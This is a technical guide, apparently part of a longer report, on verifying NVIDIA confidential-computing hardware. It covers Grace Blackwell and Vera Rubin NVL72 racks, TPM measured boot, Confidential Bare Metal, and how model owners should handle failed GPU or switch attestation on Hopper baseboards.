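NVIDIA's comparison probably understates the slowdown from protection, though, because its unprotected baseline ran without symmetric memory, a feature that speeds up communication between GPUs and can use multicast. Elsewhere, NVIDIA says this feature can make small and medium exchanges up to 2.5 times as fast on eight-GPU systems. The whole model would speed up by less, since communication is only part of the work of running it. But an owner who already uses symmetric memory could lose more speed than NVIDIA's table shows, and should test against their own fastest unprotected setup.

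## Can an NVL72 rack be verified as one unit?

A Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack can't be verified as one unit. An owner can check many of the parts, but NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a procedure that proves they form one protected machine. NVIDIA says the parts of its next-generation rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, do form one protected machine, but it hasn't explained publicly how a customer would check this.

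### Why a rack is harder than a baseboard

A Hopper baseboard in PPCIe mode has one driver, which runs in one virtual machine and keeps an encrypted session with each of the eight GPUs. An NVL72 rack has at least eighteen drivers, one for each compute tray's operating system. Each driver has sessions with only the four GPUs in its own tray, so the driver on tray 1 can't verify that the GPUs in tray 2 are genuine or identify the software using them.

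Programs in a rack still share memory across trays. The release notes for NVIDIA's DGX GB300, a later Grace Blackwell rack, list a service called IMEX that handles this sharing. A program on one tray exports a region of GPU memory, a program on another tray imports it, and the GPUs then read and write it over NVLink. One operating system controls both ends of such a transfer on a baseboard, but in a rack the transfer depends on two separate computers, and a tray with altered software could request memory on a healthy one. An owner would want each tray to block sharing until the other had passed attestation. NVIDIA doesn't appear to document a way to require that.

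The switches are also harder for the owner to control. Each of the nine switch trays runs NVOS, NVIDIA's version of Linux for switches. Where several customers share a rack, the operator has to administer the switch trays, because no customer could safely let another do it. The administrator can divide the GPUs into NVLink partitions, and the GB300 software supports one default partition and several user partitions. The operator of a shared rack therefore decides which other GPUs can reach the owner's.

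Renting a single tray doesn't avoid the problem, because two GPUs in the same tray still exchange data through the switch trays. Each GPU in an NVL72 rack has one link to every switch chip and no spare links. The 397-billion-parameter model would therefore still use the switch trays, even though it would fit on two GPUs from a GB300 rack, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each.

A rack's wiring is also more exposed than a baseboard's. A device that fits between a tray and the copper cartridge it plugs into would be difficult to build at NVLink speeds, but installing it wouldn't require cutting into a circuit board. An owner who worries about the operator's staff therefore has more reason to insist on NVLink encryption in a rack than on a baseboard.

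### What an owner can check in a Grace Blackwell rack

| Part | Number | Evidence available | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | A signed report from each | Which partition the GPU is in |
| Switch chips | 18 | NVIDIA's current list of attestable devices doesn't name this generation | The firmware, unless the operator can supply a report |
| Computers in the switch trays | 9 | A signed quote from each one's TPM | Most of the software that runs after the firmware |
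| Compute-tray software | 18 operating systems | No confidential virtual machine documented for Grace CPUs | Whether the expected software is running |
| Network adapters | Depends on the model | A signed report from supported adapters | How the operator has configured the network |

The GPUs are the easiest part of the rack to verify. They belong to the same generation as those on a Blackwell baseboard, so the single-GPU procedure should also work here. The owner would run it on each of the eighteen trays and could send them all the same nonce.

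It is less certain that the switch chips can be attested. The current version (5.0) of NVIDIA's device attestation documentation describes signed SPDM reports from the NVLink 6 switch chip, three generations of ConnectX network adapters and the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. But NVLink 6 belongs to the Vera Rubin generation. Grace Blackwell uses the previous version of NVLink, whose switch isn't on NVIDIA's list. An owner should ask the operator for a sample switch report before writing a policy that requires eighteen of them, one from each switch chip.

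The network adapters are worth checking because they can usually read and write a server's memory directly. The list includes the ConnectX-8, which the GB300 uses. NVIDIA publishes reference values for these devices in a format called CoRIM, so owners can write their own verifiers. It also provides the certificates through a public web service, NVIDIA Device Identity Services.

That still leaves the switch tray's own computer, which NVIDIA calls the COMex. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025), it has a server-grade CPU and a separate TPM, the kind of security chip that Proof of Cloud uses to identify servers. The TPM records how the computer started:

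1. As each piece of firmware or software loads, the firmware measures it and sends the measurement to the TPM.
2. The TPM adds the measurement to one of its platform configuration registers (PCRs).
3. A verifier asks for the state of the machine.
4. The TPM returns a quote, which contains the register values and a signature from its attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the values with known good ones.

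Software can't write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which means the TPM joins the current value to the new measurement and hashes the two together:

`new value = hash(old value ‖ measurement)`

A malicious boot loader can therefore add measurements but can't erase the firmware's measurement of it. The registers reset only when the machine restarts.

The quote reports eight of these registers, but NVIDIA provides reference values for only two:

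| Register | What it records | Reference value from NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 0 | Core boot firmware and the drivers built into it | Yes |
| PCR 1 | Platform configuration | No |
| PCR 2 | Additional firmware drivers and applications | No |
| PCR 3 | Settings and data for those drivers and applications | No |
| PCR 4 | The boot loaders that start the operating system | No |
| PCR 5 | Boot manager settings and the disk's partition table | No |
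| PCR 6 | Measurements specific to the manufacturer | No |
| PCR 7 | The secure boot policy and the authority behind it | Yes |

The reference value for PCR 0 lets the owner check that the firmware is genuine. The one for PCR 7 lets the owner check which signatures the firmware accepts, so if the policy accepts only NVIDIA's, the boot loader must have carried an NVIDIA signature. But an old boot loader with a known flaw could also carry a valid signature. PCR 4 would distinguish it, but the owner has no reference value from NVIDIA for PCR 4.

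An owner can partly fill this gap by comparing the trays. If all nine run the same version of NVOS, their PCR 4 values should match, and a tray with a different boot loader would stand out. This wouldn't help against an operator who had altered all nine. The owner could also record the values when a trusted installer sets up the rack, but would have to record them again after every software update.

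None of the eight registers is meant to record programs that start after the operating system, such as the software that sets NVLink partitions. An operator could also cause harm without altering that software, because moving a GPU into or out of a partition is an ordinary administrative task. All nine quotes could be valid while the operator's own GPU is in the owner's partition.

A smaller weakness is that the TPM is a separate chip. It can record only what it receives over the wires from the CPU, so somebody with physical access could in principle restart the TPM and feed it the measurements of a healthy machine.

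### Collecting evidence through the management network

In the baseboard procedures, the software that uses a GPU also collects evidence from it through the same driver. Engineers call this in-band attestation. In out-of-band attestation, a separate management controller collects the evidence over its own connection to the device. Nertney and Gilson list out-of-band attestation among the new uses NVIDIA is developing for attestation, along with what they call fleet intelligence.

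The hardware for this is already common. NVIDIA's April 2026 release notes for the DGX GB300 list two management controllers, the BMC and the HMC, among the components that need firmware (NVIDIA, 2026). Controllers like these run even when the tray's operating system is not running, and administrators use them to restart machines and install firmware. SPDM, the protocol used for the device reports, works over the slow management buses inside a server as well as over PCIe.

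Out-of-band attestation lets an operator with thousands of GPUs check every device before a customer arrives and again after the customer leaves, without logging in to the customer's operating system. It suits switch trays particularly well because customers' software doesn't run there.

It is less useful on its own to a model owner, because the operator controls the management network. The controller could fetch a valid report from another rack. On a baseboard, the driver's encrypted session might reveal that a report came from other hardware, but the controller has no part in that session.

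The two methods could support each other. Suppose the operator collects the identities of all 72 GPUs through the management network and publishes a signed list of them as the contents of rack 12. The owner then gets reports from sixteen GPUs through its own drivers and checks their identities against the list. A match would tie the GPUs doing the work to the operator's record of the rack. The owner would have to trust that record, but somebody could later check the signed list to see whether the operator had lied.

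### Why a full list of devices isn't enough

Suppose the owner rents four compute trays, with sixteen GPUs in total, and receives sixteen valid GPU reports and nine valid quotes from the switch trays. The owner then has an inventory, a list of genuine devices in approved states. But the owner wants a protected domain, in which those sixteen GPUs can share plaintext with each other and nothing else can read it.

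For that, the owner would also need to know four things:

- The NVLink partition contains the sixteen GPUs and no others, or any others lack the keys.
- Each GPU encrypts its NVLink traffic with keys that only the other fifteen hold.
- Approved software is running on all four trays, and it holds the sessions with those particular GPUs.
- If a GPU or tray joins later, it gets no keys until the owner has attested it.

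How much the first condition matters depends on how Blackwell manages its NVLink keys, which NVIDIA hasn't explained. If the GPUs or their drivers issue keys only to devices they have checked, a seventeenth GPU in the partition would receive ciphertext. If every GPU in a partition automatically receives the same key, whoever controls the partition also decides who can read the data.

Extending Hopper's topology check to the rack wouldn't show how the GPUs are partitioned. All 72 GPUs connect to the same eighteen switch chips, and partitions are settings that don't change the wiring, so GPUs belonging to different customers would report identical lists of switches. The check could still show that the sixteen GPUs share a rack.

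A better test would have each GPU sign a list of the GPUs it currently shares keys with. For the four trays, the owner would expect sixteen lists, each naming the other fifteen GPUs. A missing entry would show that a GPU had dropped out, and an extra entry would show that one from outside the group had joined. NVIDIA's published claims for Blackwell include no such list.

Verification is easier if one customer rents the whole rack. The rack's own GPUs use every switch port, so there is none left for an extra one. If the customer could prove that 72 different GPU reports came from this rack, no GPU in it could belong to anyone else. PPCIe requires one customer to take the entire baseboard for the same reason, though a whole rack costs far more. The customer would still need that proof and would have to trust the software on the trays.

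### Does Grace Blackwell support confidential computing at all?

Sources have disagreed about whether an NVL72 rack can be verified as one unit. The August 2025 paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur covers up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, which matches a baseboard. Supermicro's marketing page *Secure AI* presents NVIDIA's confidential computing as a feature of both the HGX B300 baseboards and the GB300 NVL72 racks the company sells.

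The Supermicro page's claim about the rack is weaker because the page describes the CPU's part of the protection as Intel TDX or AMD SEV. A GB300 NVL72 has 36 NVIDIA Grace CPUs, which have neither. The description fits the HGX B300, which uses Intel or AMD processors, and Supermicro seems to have applied it to both products.

In the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a developer asked whether larger Grace Blackwell chips such as the GB200 also lack confidential computing, as the small GB10 does. The reply was "This is specific to the GB10". That suggests the GB200's GPUs have the necessary hardware, but the reply doesn't explain what would protect data on the CPU.

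NVIDIA's documentation for confidential virtual machines omits the Grace CPU. Confidential containers run inside such virtual machines, and NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists only AMD and Intel CPUs for those containers.

According to a Chinese news report, 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA announced on October 21, 2026 that it had extended its confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72, and Google Cloud extended its support to A4X Max instances, which use the GB300 version of the rack. The same day, NVIDIA introduced a way to deploy confidential computing without virtual machines.

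Both sides of the disagreement were therefore partly right. Grace Blackwell racks are now on NVIDIA's list, probably through the new bare-metal method, since NVIDIA still documents no confidential virtual machine on Grace. But supporting confidential computing on a rack's hosts is not the same as attesting 72 GPUs as one machine, and the announcement as reported includes no commitment to do that for Grace Blackwell.

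An owner about to rent a rack should check its current support status, because NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns that "Support status changes quickly" and directs readers to the compatibility matrix and the latest release documentation. The matrix has no CPU column, so an owner who finds a GPU listed with CC mode still wouldn't know what protects the Grace side of a tray.

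### What Confidential Bare Metal changes

The new method is called Confidential Bare Metal. A customer rents a whole bare-metal server and runs it directly, without the provider's hypervisor. 新浪网 reports that AI developers can use the method on dedicated servers owned by a cloud company or another business, and manage the software themselves. NVIDIA's product page similarly describes labs and model owners that "operate and verify the environment themselves", with the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary, but it discusses only running models on premises.

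The provider supplies the building, power, network and hardware. The AI developer installs the operating system, the GPU driver and the software that runs the model, and its own staff administer the machine.

NVIDIA's documentation distinguishes three deployment methods by where the boundary lies:

| Method | What the customer controls | What the boundary keeps out | Condition or remaining trust |
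|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential Bare Metal | The host and all its software | The infrastructure owner | The customer's host software and administrators remain trusted |
| Confidential virtual machine | The virtual machine and what runs in it | The host's privileged software | The required deployment controls must be in place |
| Confidential containers | The container workload | The host's privileged software | The control plane must be separate, and the system must enforce the workload's policy |

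A confidential virtual machine puts the trust boundary inside the server, between the customer and the provider's hypervisor. On bare metal, the boundary surrounds the whole host, and there is no provider's hypervisor to guard against. This would explain how NVIDIA can support Grace without an equivalent of TDX or SEV-SNP.

The larger boundary also requires trusting more software and more people. With a confidential virtual machine, an owner can approve a small image that nobody can log in to, including the owner's staff. NVIDIA says that on bare metal, the customer's administrators remain trusted. If a dishonest employee or an intruder took over an administrator's account at the AI developer, the boundary wouldn't stop them from copying the weights.

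Confidential Bare Metal also leaves the model's users less protected. A hospital might send patient records to a virtual machine whose approved software keeps no logs. If the same model runs on Confidential Bare Metal, the hospital must also trust the AI developer's administrators. The method is therefore better at protecting a developer's weights from the provider than at protecting a customer's prompts from the developer.

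NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* similarly says that ordinary bare metal offers the best isolation between customers and greatly reduces the access an operator may have, but costs the most. Part of the cost comes from cleaning each machine between customers. NVIDIA concludes that virtual machines probably meet most needs for less money. An AI developer that already rents whole racks would pay much of the cost of bare metal anyway.

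Even with reduced access, the provider may still run the management controllers, which can restart a host or replace its firmware. 新浪网 lists hardware isolation, cryptographic attestation and access controls as protections, but doesn't explain how they apply to those controllers. NVIDIA also says that the infrastructure owner is outside the "runtime" boundary. The word "runtime" may matter because the provider handles the hardware before the customer's software starts, so the customer needs proof that nobody has tampered with the machine by then.

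Attestation is supposed to supply that proof. The GPUs presumably do this with their usual signed reports. The host's software is harder to verify because a Grace host has no processor quote to identify the running image. A developer can send the provider its own operating system, but that doesn't show that the machine started that system instead of an altered copy.

A measured boot like the one on the switch trays could fill that gap. The developer knows which boot loader and operating system it installed, so it could calculate the expected register values without references from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's public descriptions of Confidential Bare Metal don't specify whether it works this way. They also don't specify what, if anything, encrypts the CPU's memory against a probe, although 新浪网 reports that the method protects models and data in memory.

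The rack's main difficulty remains on bare metal because each compute tray is still a separate host. A developer that rents eighteen trays has eighteen trust boundaries, and traffic between them crosses switch trays. NVIDIA refers to "dedicated hosts" but doesn't mention who controls the switches. A developer renting a whole rack should also ask for control of the partition settings, or at least for a contract that forbids the provider from changing them.

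### What NVIDIA claims for Vera Rubin

Like its predecessor, the Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, with NVLink switches between them. NVIDIA says it creates "a unified security domain" covering all the GPUs, CPUs and the links between them. It protects the programs running on the GPUs, along with the GPUs' memory and registers (small stores that hold values during a calculation). It is supposed to keep models, training data and prompts isolated even when customers share the infrastructure.

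The main difference from Grace Blackwell is the CPU. NVIDIA executive Dion Harris attributed the new rack's "first rack-scale" trusted execution environment to confidential-computing features in the Vera CPU, according to a report on NVIDIA's briefing in CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server*. A trusted execution environment is an area that hardware protects from the rest of a machine, and a confidential virtual machine is one kind. Harris's statement is consistent with NVIDIA's hardware list, which doesn't include Grace. It also suggests that any earlier support for Grace Blackwell did not protect a whole rack.

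The claim also covers encryption. When NVIDIA presented the rack in January 2026, VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every bus across the GPUs, the CPUs and NVLink. That would include NVLink-C2C, the link between a CPU and its GPUs, which carries 1.8 terabytes per second according to CRN Asia. NVIDIA says NVLink and NVLink-C2C keep speeds close to those without encryption, but doesn't say whether data still passes through a bounce buffer, as it does on a baseboard.

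VentureBeat goes on to say that security leaders can now verify these systems cryptographically and needn't rely on contracts with cloud providers. Encrypted links alone don't give them that ability. A customer also needs to know which devices hold the keys, and that depends on attestation, about which NVIDIA has published much less:

| Subject | What NVIDIA has published | What an owner would still need |
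|---|---|---|
| Vera CPUs | They have confidential-computing features | The contents of their evidence and how to check it |
| Rubin GPUs | Hardware protects their memory, registers and programs | A list of claims, as Hopper and Blackwell have |
| NVLink | The rack encrypts it | How the GPUs get their keys, and when the keys change |
| Switch chips | They produce signed SPDM reports, and NVIDIA supplies reference values | Whether the rack's result includes those reports |
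| Several trays together | A "multi-node solution", which Nertney and Gilson named in June 2026 | How one tray checks another |
| The whole rack | It forms a single security domain | A signed result that identifies all the members |

The switch chips are the best documented. NVIDIA is both the endorser, which vouches for the devices' identities, and the provider of reference values. An owner can build a verifier from the published formats.

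The multi-node solution matters more but is much less clear. Nertney and Gilson's abstract describes attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches "as a unified trusted system", which is what an owner wants, but calls this a challenge. One plausible design would run a confidential virtual machine on each tray, have the virtual machines attest each other, and give NVLink keys only to GPUs whose virtual machines pass. The signed result could then list the members of the group. NVIDIA hasn't published enough to show whether its product resembles this design.

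### What had shipped by December 2026

NVIDIA's repeated announcements of Vera Rubin production make the dates confusing. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*, from June 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang said in January and again in March that the platform was in production. The June announcement described a ramp to full production, with a launch in the fall.

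Working hardware doesn't mean customers can use every security feature. NVIDIA described the Blackwell baseboard's eight-GPU mode months before the driver supported it. In the June announcement, NVIDIA wrote that Vera Rubin "was designed with" confidential computing for a trusted execution environment at rack scale, but it gave no date for the software.

The lists of cloud companies also don't show which ones offer NVIDIA's confidential computing across a whole rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names eleven providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including CoreWeave, IBM Cloud, Lambda and Microsoft Azure, but a provider could be on that list because it offers single Hopper GPUs. The October announcement names several of the same companies as supporting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

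Here is what the public record supports as of early December:

| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 hardware | In full production since June, with a launch planned for the fall |
| Attestation of NVLink 6 switch chips | Documented |
| Confidential computing on Grace Blackwell NVL72 | NVIDIA announced support in October |
| Google's A4X Max instances | Google extended support to them, according to the October report |
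| Confidential computing on HGX Rubin NVL8 and DGX Rubin NVL8 | NVIDIA announced support in October |
| Cohere's Model Vault on Confidential Bare Metal | Planned |
| Confidential computing in NVIDIA's DSX OS software | Planned |
| One signed result for a Vera Rubin rack | No public procedure or sample |

The two NVL8 systems, successors to the eight-GPU baseboard, each have eight Rubin GPUs and x86 processors. If an owner's model fits on eight GPUs, an NVL8 system may be easier to attest than part of a rack, because one operating system can control all eight GPUs.

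An owner who needs a Vera Rubin rack can test a provider's claim that it can be verified as one unit by asking for a sample result from a running rack. The result should list every GPU, CPU and tray in the group, include a nonce the owner chose, and state that the members share NVLink keys with nobody else. If the provider can offer only 72 separate GPU reports, the owner would get a list of GPUs without evidence that they form a single isolated unit.

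## What happens when one GPU or switch on a baseboard fails?

If one of the twelve devices on a Hopper baseboard fails attestation, the model owner should withhold the key from the whole board. The GPUs exchange plaintext in PPCIe mode, which NVIDIA supports only with all eight GPUs and all four switches, so the other eleven devices can't operate without the failed one. Many failures have harmless causes, such as an outdated driver or a network fault, but a dishonest operator can produce some of the same errors.

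### What each kind of failure suggests

| Failure | Where it appears | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Missing GPU or switch | Device count, or earlier if a driver doesn't load | Hardware fault, driver fault or a mistake in setting up the virtual machine |
| Wrong mode | Pre-checks | Misconfiguration |
| No manifest for the firmware or driver | Attestation | Unsupported version |
| Measurements don't match | Attestation | Unsupported version, debugging mode, hardware repair or tampering |
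| Invalid signature on a report | Attestation | Corrupted data, a software bug or tampering |
| Revoked certificate | Attestation | NVIDIA no longer vouches for the device or the software version |
| Held certificate | Attestation | NVIDIA has suspended the certificate and may restore it |
| Verification service doesn't answer | Attestation | Outage, missing API key or an operator who blocks the connection |
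| Unexpected connections | Topology check | Broken link, verifier bug or a report from another board |

Wrong wiring is unlikely on a baseboard, because the NVLink connections are copper traces in the circuit board. A failed topology check could come from a software bug like the one NVIDIA fixed for the H800. The check would also fail if the operator had substituted a report from another board, so the owner should treat a failure as a possible attack until somebody finds the cause.

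Missing devices usually have a more ordinary cause. NVIDIA warns that version 1.6.0 of the Hopper baseboard firmware can make a GPU drop off the PCIe bus during boot in PPCIe mode. On NVIDIA's forum, the thread *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error* describes switches that failed to start in an eight-GPU virtual machine. The user had put all twelve devices in PPCIe mode, rebooted several times and tried servers from different vendors. Since the problem recurred on different servers, a setup mistake or a software fault seems more likely than broken switches. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Guide* for the verifier traces one switch warning to a switch driver that doesn't match the GPU driver.

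Mismatched measurements are harder to interpret, because genuine GPUs can produce them. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently turning off a faulty memory channel, which changes the GPU's measurements. According to NVIDIA, drivers older than 550.127.05 don't recognize the repair, so a repaired GPU fails attestation, even though it works normally, until the operator installs a newer driver.

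*Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot on GCP* (lripoll96, 2026) describes another case, still unexplained, in which a single H100 on Google Cloud passed attestation on March 1 and failed the next day, after the virtual machine rebooted. The attestation report's signature, nonce and certificates were good. Only firmware record 9 was wrong, and it held the same value as in a failure on February 19. Further reboots didn't help, but fully stopping the virtual machine and starting it again did.

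The repeated value rules out random corruption but not altered firmware, which would also produce the same value every time. The link with reboots makes a bug more likely, but an owner who saw only the failed result couldn't tell a bug from altered firmware.

After a mismatch, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to reset the device, reload the driver and attest again, and to stop using the device if it still fails. This is reasonable for an accidental fault, but a remote owner should also keep the failed result and check that the next one has the same unique device identifier. If GPU 3 fails and then passes with a different identifier, the operator has either replaced it or sent somebody else's report.

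Software that retries every NRAS error in the 5000s would treat a revoked GPU as a temporary outage. Web services conventionally use codes in the 500s for server faults, and programs often retry after those. The edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for the older Python tools lists NRAS error codes from 4001 to 4021 and from 5000 to 5016. The 5000s include real service faults such as 5000, but also 5002 for a revoked certificate and 5009 for a missing manifest.

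An operator who controls the network can also cause an outage on purpose, for example to stop a verifier from learning that NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. The owner therefore shouldn't release the key just because a service is down. According to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, a company that can't tolerate such interruptions can ask NVIDIA for Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of manifests and revocation data on the company's premises. A missing API key can also look like an outage, since NVIDIA announced that its attestation services would require one from August 15, 2025.

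### Two failed runs

Suppose a server uses driver 550.90.07 and GPU 3 has a repaired memory channel. In the sequence that NVIDIA publishes for the PPCIE Verifier, the run would go like this:

1. The program counts eight GPUs and four switches. The pre-checks pass, because every device is in PPCIe mode.
2. The program collects evidence from all eight GPUs. The signatures, certificates and nonce are valid, but GPU 3's measurements don't match the manifests.
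3. The policy rejects GPU 3, so GPU attestation fails as a whole, although the other seven GPUs have nothing wrong with them.
4. The program doesn't collect evidence from the switches, because that step depends on the GPUs passing. It therefore never attests the switches or checks the topology.
5. The program works out the overall result and prints the status of each stage.

In NVIDIA's example of a successful run, the program prints one result for all eight GPUs. If it does the same after a failure, an administrator would have to check the log to find out which GPU failed. The administrator also wouldn't know whether a switch was faulty until somebody had fixed that GPU and run the program again.

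Now suppose the server has a newer driver and all eight GPUs pass, but switch C runs a different BIOS version from the one its manifest describes. The program collects evidence from the four switches, rejects switch C, and skips the only remaining check, which is the topology check. NVIDIA's C++ SDK has separate error codes for this mismatch, an invalid signature, and a wrong nonce.

| Stage | GPU 3 rejected | Switch C rejected |
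|---|---|---|
| GPU pre-checks | Pass | Pass |
| Switch pre-checks | Pass | Pass |
| GPU attestation | Fail | Pass |
| Switch attestation | Skipped | Fail |
| Topology check | Skipped | Skipped |
| Ready state | NVIDIA doesn't specify | NVIDIA doesn't specify |

The switch failure is easier for a remote owner to miss. NRAS would have signed eight good GPU results before the program checked the switches, and an operator could forward those and omit the switch results. An owner whose policy covered only GPUs would then release the key to a board with a rejected switch. Every GPU connects to switch C, so the switch could probably read some plaintext from all eight.

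NVIDIA's description of the PPCIE Verifier includes a step that sets the GPUs' ready state, but gives no condition for it. NVIDIA writes that its older single-GPU verifier sets the state "based on the Attestation results", so the PPCIE Verifier presumably makes the GPUs ready after a pass and leaves them blocked after a failure. An owner shouldn't rely on this without a test.

Whichever it is, the answer should be the same for all eight GPUs. The function that reads the setting in NVIDIA's management library, *cuda.bindings.nvml.system_get_conf_compute_gpus_ready_state*, takes no GPU number and returns one value. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* likewise calls the setting the "GPUs/System Ready State". The command that changes it doesn't select a GPU either, so an administrator can't use it to block GPU 3 and let the other seven work.

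An administrator can test, without breaking anything, whether the program withholds the ready state after a failure. Version 2 accepts a policy file, so the administrator could start a new virtual machine, run the program with a policy that rejects every device, and then read the ready state with `nvidia-smi conf-compute -grs`. If the GPUs are ready, the program doesn't withhold the state. The administrator could also check the verifier's source code, which NVIDIA publishes.

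### Can the other seven GPUs keep working?

Seven H100s have 560 gigabytes of memory between them, enough for the weights of the 397-billion-parameter model. But NVIDIA doesn't support PPCIe with only seven GPUs.

An administrator might still get seven GPUs to run by removing GPU 3 from the virtual machine and setting the ready state by hand. NVIDIA doesn't document whether the driver would prevent this. The topology check would probably fail, because the switches could still list GPU 3 as a neighbor and the verifier would have no report from it.

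The limit also makes sense for security, because GPU 3 would stay connected to the switches. The owner would need proof that Fabric Manager had cut GPU 3 off and that nobody could reconnect it. NVIDIA describes no such evidence for a board in PPCIe mode.

The operator can instead switch the server to ordinary CC mode. The virtual machine has to shut down first, because the host commands that Lenovo Press gives for the switch reset each GPU as they change its mode. GPU 3 would still fail attestation, but the operator could assign the other seven to separate virtual machines, which the owner would attest one at a time.

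Running the seven remaining GPUs separately defeats the main purpose of renting a baseboard, which is to let the GPUs share a model. The owner could run seven copies of a model that fits in 80 gigabytes, but not the 397-billion-parameter model. To run that one, the owner would realistically have to move to another baseboard.

CC mode is more useful when a switch fails. No customer uses NVLink in that mode, so the rejected switch shouldn't matter and all eight GPUs could keep working on smaller models. An operator with many customers might reasonably keep the board in CC mode until a replacement arrives.

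### Which gate protects the model owner?

When a device fails, two separate controls protect the owner's model. The GPUs don't accept work unless they are set to the ready state, and the owner refuses to release the key, so nobody can decrypt the weights. Only withholding the key protects the owner from a dishonest operator.

Anyone with root access in the virtual machine can set the ready state without attesting the GPUs. In Google Cloud's *Verify Confidential Computing is enabled on GPUs*, for example, the user confirms that CC mode is on and then sets the ready state, with no attestation in between. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the ready state is already on in devtools mode, which is meant for debugging. A GPU in that mode accepts work even though it will fail attestation.

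Whether an operator can change the setting depends on whose software is running. If the operator supplied the virtual machine's image, the operator may have root access and with it could set a rejected GPU to ready. If the owner built the image and left out any way to log in, the operator can't easily run the command. The owner's software can then use the ready state to avoid starting work too early, but the owner still needs the CPU's evidence to know that this image is running.

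Key release is different because the operator doesn't control the computer that makes the decision. Even if the operator sets every GPU to ready, edits the verifier's output and hides the log, the weights remain encrypted. To get the key, the operator has to pass the owner's checks with false evidence, for example borrowed reports and a forged processor quote like those in the TEE.fail attack.

This protects only what the owner's key encrypts. Users who send prompts to a server need their own safeguard, because the GPUs could be running a different model or none. A hospital could have its software check the same attestation results before it sends patient records. Otherwise, the hospital depends on the model owner having checked them properly.

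### Should an owner accept a held certificate?

Version 1 of the PPCIE Verifier had an option, `--allow-hold-cert`, for accepting certificates that NVIDIA had put on hold. NVIDIA doesn't list that option for version 2, although `nvattest` still has one.

The answer should depend on which certificate NVIDIA has suspended. If it belongs to the manifest for a driver version, the measurements still show which driver is running, but NVIDIA may have found a problem with that driver. If it belongs to the GPU itself, somebody may have stolen the key behind the report, in which case everything else in the report could be false.

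An owner might accept a held driver manifest for a few days, because every server with that driver version would fail at once, and rejecting them all could shut down a service before the operator could install a new driver. The owner would first want to know why NVIDIA suspended the certificate. If attackers could use a flaw in the driver to read GPU memory, a few days would be too long. Accepting a held device certificate is much harder to justify, because the operator can usually move the work to another board.

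The owner's policy can distinguish between certificate holds, unlike a single setting that allows them all. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's claims has separate entries for the certificates behind the GPU's report, the driver manifest and the VBIOS manifest, each with its own revocation reason. The owner could accept a hold on one named driver version until a fixed date and reject every other hold. The owner should apply this rule to the signed results rather than leave the decision to the operator.

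### How often would a whole unit fail?

Requiring every device to pass makes a large unit less reliable than any of its parts. Suppose each part fails attestation with probability *p*, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. Each part then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and a unit with *n* parts passes with this probability:

`(1 − p)^n`

The chance that at least one part fails is 1 minus that number. NVIDIA doesn't appear to publish attestation failure rates, so the values of *p* are illustrative. The last column includes a rack's 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and 18 switch chips.

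| Chance that one part fails | Eight GPUs | Baseboard with 12 parts | Rack with 126 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.12% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 11.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 11.4% | 71.8% |

At a failure rate of 0.1% per device, an operator with 1,000 Hopper baseboards would expect about twelve baseboards to fail. Twelve bad devices would then put roughly 144 out of use. The operator would lose 1.2% of its capacity, instead of the 0.1% it would lose if each device could fail alone. The eight-GPU column applies to a Blackwell board, where the owner doesn't need to attest the switches.

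Failures often have a shared cause. Each manifest on the IETF wiki's list covers a version rather than an individual device, so if NVIDIA revokes a driver manifest or its certificate expires, all eight GPUs fail attestation, along with every other GPU that uses that driver. An NRAS outage would also affect every owner who depends on it.

Suppose half of the 0.1% comes from a shared cause that affects every part, and the other half comes from independent faults. The unit then has to avoid the shared cause once and an individual fault *n* times:

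`0.9995 × 0.9995^n`

A baseboard now fails about 0.65% of the time instead of 1.2%, and a rack about 6.2% instead of 11.8%. Although these average rates are lower, the worst case is much worse. With independent faults, an operator of 1,000 boards has about twelve out of service and can move those customers to other boards. With a shared cause, all 1,000 fail at once, and spare boards with the same driver don't help.

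Operators can reduce this risk by installing new firmware and drivers on a few boards first. They can't always roll back, because NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier. Keeping some boards on a different approved driver version would help with a bad manifest, but the owner's policy would then have to allow more versions.

Repaired GPUs are an intermediate case. NVIDIA repairs them one at a time, so they may be scattered across many boards, but they fail only under the older drivers. An operator who moved a whole data center to one of those drivers could see dozens of boards fail on the same day, each apparently because of a single bad GPU.

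### When a device drops out after passing

If GPU 5 resets an hour after passing attestation, a model split across all eight GPUs stops because the other seven can't finish their calculations without it. The owner then needs to know what else may have changed while GPU 5 was unavailable.

| Event | What follows | What to attest again |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU resets | The driver starts a new session with it | All twelve devices |
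| A GPU or switch drops off the PCIe bus | The server may need a reboot | The virtual machine and all twelve devices |
| The virtual machine reboots | The driver starts new sessions, and the ready state has to be set again | The virtual machine and all twelve devices |
| The operator replaces a device | The board has a new device identity | The virtual machine and all twelve devices, with the owner's list updated |

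There is good reason to repeat all twelve reports after one reset, even though the other eleven devices passed recently. The topology check needs current reports from both the GPUs and the switches, and the reset could be part of a larger change to the board. The PPCIE Verifier also has no documented option to attest one replacement device and add it to an earlier result.

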